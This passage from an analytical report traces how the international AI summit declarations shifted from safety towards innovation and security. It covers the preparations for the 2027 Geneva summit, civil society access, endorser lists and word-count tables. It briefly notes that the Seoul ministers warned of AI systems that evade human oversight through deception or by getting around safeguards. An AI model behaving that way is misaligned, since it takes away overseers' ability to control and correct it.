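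Groups focused on AI's present harms would do worse. They could attend the second track more easily, but its main theme is opportunity. Discrimination by existing systems doesn't clearly belong in either track, except under the second track's "broader implications for society". The second track would also have little to do with the declaration, which governments sign and the press covers.

The same problem would affect many countries. The proposed core group has no member from Africa or Latin America, not even Kenya, which the memo itself lists in the international network of AI safety institutes. The memo acknowledges that a small group could look exclusive and that separating advanced AI from the rest of AI policy might create artificial divisions, but argues that small groups reach agreements faster and that broader forums such as the UN already exist. This argument about efficiency is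 reasonable, but it depends on the core countries wanting to negotiate about severe risks. In 2025 the United States did not want to, and participants in a track reserved for that subject might have had very little to discuss.

No host has adopted the two tracks, but something like the troika has begun to appear. At the New Delhi summit, Swiss president Guy Parmelin announced that Geneva would host in 2027 and said Switzerland would work with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Hosts are now fixed about two years ahead, as the memo had recommended.

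### Preparations for Geneva

The Geneva AI Summit is scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, lists two priorities for the summit, AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The official description again includes the word "safe", but alongside innovation and in reference to how people use AI. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the summit will run back to back with AI for Good, the UN telecommunications agency's annual event demonstrating practical uses of AI.

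The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, has appointed Fabiola Gianotti to coordinate the preparations. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. The environment, transport, energy and communications department leads the work within the administration. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the council promises that sponsors' money will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. This written promise is useful, but it doesn't cover the other ways companies can influence a host.

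People outside the government could comment before it settled its priorities. On 1 April 2026 ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, and the conference GenAI Zürich held a roundtable at the government's invitation. About 40 people took part, including some from civil society, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit*. ICT4Peace (2026) asked them, among other things, how to organise the preparations to make the most of Swiss habits of inclusivity and cooperation. The organisers combined the answers with written submissions from an open call and sent the government a report, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026).

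This was more than 14 months before the summit. The government presented its two goals in July and confirmed the strategic direction on 12 August, so the advice came early enough to affect them, unlike most of the consultation before Bletchley. But the roundtable was by invitation only, and the priorities are so general that almost any advice would be consistent with them.

Consultation continues through "Road to Geneva", a series of events that BAKOM describes as open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. One event, on public and trustworthy AI infrastructure, took place at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru on 1 December 2026. Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build* lists government officials, researchers, academics and technology experts among the participants but mentions no civil society groups. Anyone can announce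 an event through the summit's website, so the quality of the series will depend on who can afford to organise events.

Switzerland has been clearer about which politicians it wants to attend than about which organisations. It prefers ministers responsible for AI to heads of state and government, and it will invite the countries that have hosted before. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, said this would allow "concrete" discussions, according to cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). A meeting of ministers would attract less attention than one of presidents, but it might suit outside experts, because ministers included them in their meeting in Seoul when leaders had not.

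The official announcement says that people from academia, the private sector and civil society will take part, but it gives no criteria for choosing them. In its first plan, in June 2025, the Swiss government said it would work with partners from the scientific and business communities. The plan stressed international law and fundamental rights but did not mention charities or unions. The summit already has one business partner. digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* describes the association, which promotes Switzerland's digital economy, as an official partner and announces a "major global side event".

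### Pressure from the Swiss parliament

Rösti has consistently argued for very little regulation. In September 2026 he told digitalswitzerland's annual forum that innovation can rarely be slowed down, and that companies should set most of the standards for trustworthy AI. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that he kept to this view even though heads of large AI companies had just called for a slower pace. He welcomed their caution as a sign that companies were managing their own risks. He wants the Geneva summit to produce a joint declaration that the United Arab Emirates could develop further in 2028.

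On 2 October, members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, from all six parliamentary groups asked the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) presented this as growing pressure on the minister. According to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*, the sponsors thought that being a good host was not enough, and wanted more resources and an explicit goal so that the summit would work towards results that others could check.

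Their motions are specific by the standards of these summits. They would have the government do three things, as cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* sets out:

- Work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, based on what those models can do and the effects they have.
- Support an international network for shared safety standards and for independent evaluation and verification.
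- Strengthen Swiss projects that provide technical infrastructure.

In November the Federal Council said it was willing to accept the motions but gave no reasons. It had rejected a different motion, on international rules for severe AI risks, although it partly agreed with the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). A Swiss motion binds the government only after both chambers have passed it, and the National Council was to vote next. Even if passed, an instruction to work towards standards would not oblige other countries to accept them.

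Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council and one of the sponsors, wrote in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government had become enthusiastic after some hesitation. He wants countries to negotiate rules for the greatest risks from critical AI systems in Geneva, as they have done for large banks in Basel. He also proposes that a Swiss cybersecurity testing institute examine AI models independently, because developers still do most of the testing of their own products. The Ada Lovelace Institute had said something similar before the Seoul summit, and safety researchers had wanted much the same from government testing.

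The motions, which politicians put forward in the host's parliament, would restore much of the Bletchley agenda. They followed the AI incidents of summer 2026, which had made loss of control a more practical concern. Isabelle Chappuis, another sponsor, warned of automated cyberattacks, but the sponsors' reported arguments were about the rapid growth of AI capabilities and the lack of tools to control them, and did not cite a particular incident. The incidents and the executives' calls to slow down probably made the motions easier to support, but they did not change the summit's official theme, which the government had chosen in August and has kept.

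On 9 November, ahead of the Geneva summit, Macron brought together a group of governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, to support independent evaluations and better incident reporting, according to Libnanews' *Sicurezza internazionale dell'AI* (2026). The evaluations are supposed to cover malicious use and loss of control, which Macron's own envoy had left off the Paris agenda. The announcement set no timetable or penalties. This small group of governments and leading developers discussing severe risks by themselves looks a lot like the first track that Velasco and colleagues had proposed. The report of the meeting mentions no civil society participants.

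### The UN's more open alternative

The UN held its own meeting, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states, whereas a country needs an invitation from the host to attend the summits. About 4,000 people from governments, companies, research and civil society took part, and the organisers received more than 1,500 written contributions, according to Alliancy's *Gouvernance mondiale de l’IA* (2026). Groups that could not afford to travel could therefore submit their views in writing.

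A preliminary report from the UN's panel of 40 experts also gave the Dialogue a scientific basis. The panel found that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than the means of measuring and governing them, and that the companies being evaluated still largely defined the methods for judging safety. Safety-focused researchers and groups concerned with AI's present harms have both made the second point.

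The Dialogue offered wider access but less power to make decisions. It was not meant to negotiate a treaty, and only member states were entitled to a place. Speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty countries that Switzerland chaired that year, Rösti called for processes that were genuinely open to all stakeholders and said the UN should set an example in its own practice, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The next session of the Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, a month before Switzerland hosts the Geneva summit.

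## How the declarations moved between safety, security and innovation

Governments endorsed five main texts at the four summits: the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the Paris Statement and the New Delhi Declaration. These texts are the best public record of what governments could agree to put in writing about AI at the time.

The table shows how often seven words appear in each text per 1,000 words, with the number of uses in brackets.

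| Word | Bletchley (about 1,135 words) | Seoul Declaration (682) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (1,771) | Paris (796) | New Delhi (891) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 10.6 (12) | 11.7 (8) | 11.3 (20) | 5.0 (4) | 0 |
| Security | 0.9 (1) | 0 | 3.4 (6) | 0 | 2.2 (2) |
| Risk | 15.9 (18) | 5.9 (4) | 12.4 (22) | 1.3 (1) | 0 |
| Innovation | 1.8 (2) | 4.4 (3) | 4.0 (7) | 3.8 (3) | 3.4 (3) |
| Inclusive | 5.3 (6) | 2.9 (2) | 1.7 (3) | 5.0 (4) | 0 |
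| Sustainable | 2.6 (3) | 4.4 (3) | 1.1 (2) | 7.5 (6) | 0 |
| Civil society | 0.9 (1) | 1.5 (1) | 1.1 (2) | 1.3 (1) | 0 |

The count covers the body of each English text, but not titles, section headings, footnotes or closing lists of signatories. It includes plurals and hyphenated forms, so "risks" and "risk-based" both count as "risk". It excludes related words such as "safe", "secure", "cybersecurity" and "inclusivity". The texts are the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the copies published by the Australian government, the Prime Minister of Canada and India's Ministry of External Affairs.

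Use of "risk" and "safety" fell most between Seoul and Paris. "Risk" appeared 22 times in the Seoul Ministerial Statement and once in the Paris Statement, while "safety" fell to less than half its earlier rate. Neither word appeared in the New Delhi text.

The rate for "innovation" more than doubled between Bletchley and Seoul, while "safety" stayed as common as before. "Innovation" has become slightly less common since then, so it did not simply replace "safety". The New Delhi text has more about putting AI to use, with six uses of "adoption" compared with none in the Bletchley Declaration.

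### What the count misses

Several of the numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. One more mention of civil society in the Seoul Declaration would have doubled its rate. The results also depend on which word forms are counted. "Inclusivity" was one of the Seoul leaders' three headline goals and appears three times in their declaration. Counting it with "inclusive" would put Seoul ahead of Bletchley instead of well behind.

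A count also doesn't show what a word refers to. The Bletchley Declaration uses "security" only once, in reference to food, and the count leaves out the governments' concern about cybersecurity. Of the six uses in the Ministerial Statement, one is in the name of the UN Security Council and another is about food and energy.

Some of the most important commitments aren't in the declarations. At Bletchley, leaders and companies set out their plan for testing models in a separate UK government statement. The Seoul Declaration only "notes" the companies' safety commitments. The count leaves out the Seoul Declaration's annex on the science of AI safety, which contains the word "safety" another 14 times.

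### Risks, requests and promises

| Text | Severe risks named | Requests to companies | Next steps | Role of civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Test frontier systems and be open about plans to limit harmful capabilities | Shared evidence, risk-based national policies, a research network, a meeting in 2024 | To work with governments, companies and academics on safety |
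| Seoul Declaration | None specifically | No new request; supports the G7's voluntary code for developers | Cooperation between safety institutes; a summit in France | To help build "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI ecosystems |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Chemical and biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight | Assess, prevent and remedy harm; consider energy use | Shared risk thresholds; further scientific reports | To help identify the thresholds |
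| Paris | None; the only risk named is to "information integrity" | None | Public-interest AI projects, observatories on energy and work, two UN initiatives | Listed among those who attended |
| New Delhi | None | None; recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" | Voluntary platforms, principles and handbooks | Not mentioned by name |

The Bletchley Declaration covered more issues than the summit's agenda. In its third paragraph, governments listed human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, and called all these issues "critically important". Groups concerned with AI's present harms could quote that passage, but the declaration set out a plan of work only for frontier AI, the safety researchers' subject.

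The Ministerial Statement has the most detail on severe risk. Ministers described how a system might escape oversight, for example through deception or by getting around its safeguards. They also recognised that it was their role to establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models and to promote credible outside evaluation of models that could pose severe risks. No other summit text comes as close to a promise to regulate. Governments took up neither duty in Paris nine months later.

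The Paris Statement gave more space to the concerns of groups focused on present harms, including working conditions, energy use, market concentration, gender equality and consumer protection. Its language on several of these was vague. For example, governments called for "a global reflection" on consumer protection and gender equality without saying who would carry it out or by when.

In the New Delhi declaration, governments mostly acknowledged initiatives. They "take note" of them six times, a diplomatic phrase that stops short of endorsement, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. In the Bletchley declaration, they "resolved" to act four times. The nearest thing to safety work in the New Delhi text is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice. It might well be useful to developers looking for a ready-made test, but they are not required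 to run one.

The New Delhi Declaration is also the only one of the five texts that doesn't mention human rights.

The declarations also became vaguer about follow-up. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations both refer to the next summit. The Paris Statement lists four later events for following up its commitments, but not the New Delhi summit, even though India co-chaired the Paris summit. The New Delhi Declaration names no future meeting.

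### When the word stays and the meaning changes

Governments at Bletchley were concerned about catastrophic harm and considered "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" to be "especially urgent". The concern in the New Delhi text is milder and vaguer, and "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" only "remains important". The drafters may have taken the similar wording from the earlier declaration, or it may be a stock expression.

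The meaning of "safety" had already begun to broaden in Seoul. In most of the Ministerial Statement the word refers to preventing harm from AI, but in the section on inclusivity, ministers praised AI's potential to strengthen "social safety nets" and protect people from disasters and accidents. A count of the word therefore combines references to AI as a source of danger with references to AI as protection against it.

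The Paris Statement introduced its promise on information integrity and transparency with the phrase "Trust and Safety", which technology companies commonly use for the teams that deal with abuse and harmful content. The promise fits that meaning of "safety" better than the meaning used at Bletchley. Two of the statement's four uses of "safety" refer to the earlier summits, and one of those is just the name of the Bletchley event.

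The official French version of the Paris Statement, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), translates all four uses of "safety" as "sécurité", a word that covers both safety and security. A French reader of the statement would therefore not see the distinction that British officials could argue over when naming an institute.

### Who endorsed each text

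| Text | Number | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU at the summit | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Netherlands, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
| Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
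| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | The Bletchley countries except Brazil, China and Ireland, plus Mexico and New Zealand |
| Paris Statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on the day | All 27 EU members, plus Armenia, Australia, Brazil, Cambodia, Canada, Chile, China, Djibouti, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Mexico, Monaco, Morocco, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Rwanda, Senegal, Serbia, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Thailand, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, Uruguay, Vatican |
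| New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency | All 27 EU members, plus Albania, Armenia, Australia, Bangladesh, Bhutan, Bolivia, Botswana, Brazil, Cambodia, Canada, Chile, China, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Egypt, Ethiopia, Fiji, Gambia, Guatemala, Guyana, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Kyrgyzstan, Liechtenstein, Maldives, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nepal, New Zealand, Norway, Oman, Paraguay, Peru, Philippines, Russia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia, Seychelles, Singapore, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Suriname, Switzerland, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Trinidad and Tobago, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States, Uzbekistan |

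New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, which is why it was on the British attendance list but not among the original signatories. Governments can also endorse a text without attending. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* reported that representatives from 19 countries were in Seoul, eight fewer than the number of countries that endorsed the ministers' statement.

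Reported totals of endorsers for the New Delhi declaration range from 86 to 91, mainly because governments kept joining. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations on 22 February, which add up to the 88 in the headline of the Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026). By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives "89 countries and the EU", which is the list of 91 without IFAD. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

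The figure to use is 92, the number of names India's Ministry of External Affairs listed on its website on 31 May 2026. The extra name is Colombia. When the summit closed on 21 February, the figure was 88.

The Paris list also grew. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives a total of 61 countries, three more than the official list of 11 February. Four Bletchley countries besides Britain and the United States are missing from that first list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. One or more of them may have signed in the following days. Of these four, all but Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text a year later.

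Changes in which governments signed can't fully explain the change in wording, because at least 19 countries, counting New Zealand, endorsed a text from every summit. They include France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. These governments endorsed the Seoul ministers' warnings about biological weapons and systems that evade oversight, and less than two years later they endorsed a text without the word "risk". The longer list of signatories in New Delhi may still have made firm language harder to keep, since Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, all had to accept the wording.

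### Civil society signatories in Paris

Unusually, an English-language Élysée press release of 11 February lists 15 institutions alongside the countries as signatories of the Paris declaration. Most are public or research bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO and Sciences Po, but the list also includes the Center for Democracy and Technology, the European consumer organisation BEUC, the Partnership on AI and the company Hugging Face. None of them works mainly on severe risks from AI.

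The French version of the same date lists only countries, the EU and a second regional body, and the Canadian copy lists no private organisations either. The English list seems to have been compiled hastily, as it names Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. It isn't clear whether the institutions formally signed and officials later removed them, or whether someone in the press office merged two lists. If the institutions did sign, Paris briefly gave a few outside groups a status that no other summit did.

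### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

The turn towards security happened mostly outside the summits. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British government announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud or child sexual abuse. They added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. They also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

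This reversed the government's promise at Bletchley that the new institute would look at bias, so groups focused on present harms lost work they had been promised. Although the institute dropped "safety" from its name, it kept most of its safety work, including its testing of frontier models and its research on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making advanced systems behave as intended.

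In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name doesn't include the word "security", but much of the centre's testing concerns it. Staff would still make voluntary testing agreements with companies and evaluate models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Lutnick also gave the centre the job of assessing foreign AI systems, and wanted it to resist what he saw as burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments.

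Neither change could have affected the Paris Statement, which governments had settled beforehand and which doesn't contain the word "security". The changes may have influenced the New Delhi declaration. India's working group on the subject was called "Safe and trusted AI", but the corresponding section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". That heading was already in the earliest public draft, which the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February 2026. Britain or the United States may have asked for it, or India may have expected them to prefer it.

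The New Delhi text uses the language of security but does not cover weapons, cyberattacks or the testing of models for dangerous abilities, all of which the two institutes study. Ministers in Seoul had covered weapons and testing under the heading "Safety" nine months before Britain renamed its institute.

### The guests and the wording

| Summit | Academic and civil society guests | Business guests | "Safety" and "risk" together, per 1,000 words |
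|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 46 organisations | 40 organisations | 26.4 |
| Seoul | 9 organisations | 18 organisations | 22.0 across both texts |
| Paris | About 500 civil society representatives | 468 business leaders | 6.3 |
| New Delhi | No published total; close to 300 people at one forum | No published total | 0 |

From smallest to largest, the summits were Seoul, Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. The two largest produced the texts with the least about safety and risk. The rank correlation between a summit's size and how much its text covers safety and risk is −0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. But four summits can be ranked in only 24 ways, and eight of those would give a correlation at least as strong in one direction or the other, so a result like this would occur by chance a third of the time.

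Other changes between the summits are a bigger difficulty than chance. The host and format changed every time, and the American administration changed between Seoul and Paris. Any of these changes could have altered both the guest list and the text, and four cases are too few to separate their effects. The guest figures also mix organisations with individuals.

A single case can count against a general claim. Seoul had the fewest outside organisations and produced the most detailed text on severe risks, so a short guest list doesn't prevent detailed commitments on paper about those risks. Paris invited hundreds of civil society representatives, but its statement mentions civil society only as a participant. The most open summit also did not produce the strongest language on rights. Companies had access to restricted sessions throughout. ANKASAM's *World leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at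 AI Seoul Summit* (2024) counts eleven private-sector participants in the leaders' session at Seoul. But the texts companies were closest to also covered risk the most, so company access alone doesn't explain why later texts left it out.

Governments replaced a sentence about AI governance in the Paris declaration during the last four days of drafting. The version that the Council of the EU circulated on 7 February 2025 said that governments had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", evidently referring to the summit's working group on governance, which spent seven months on such a map. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's two chairs, Singh and Verdier, lists its members as 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations. In the final text, the replacement sentence takes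 note of discussions in other international forums. Nobody has explained the change publicly.
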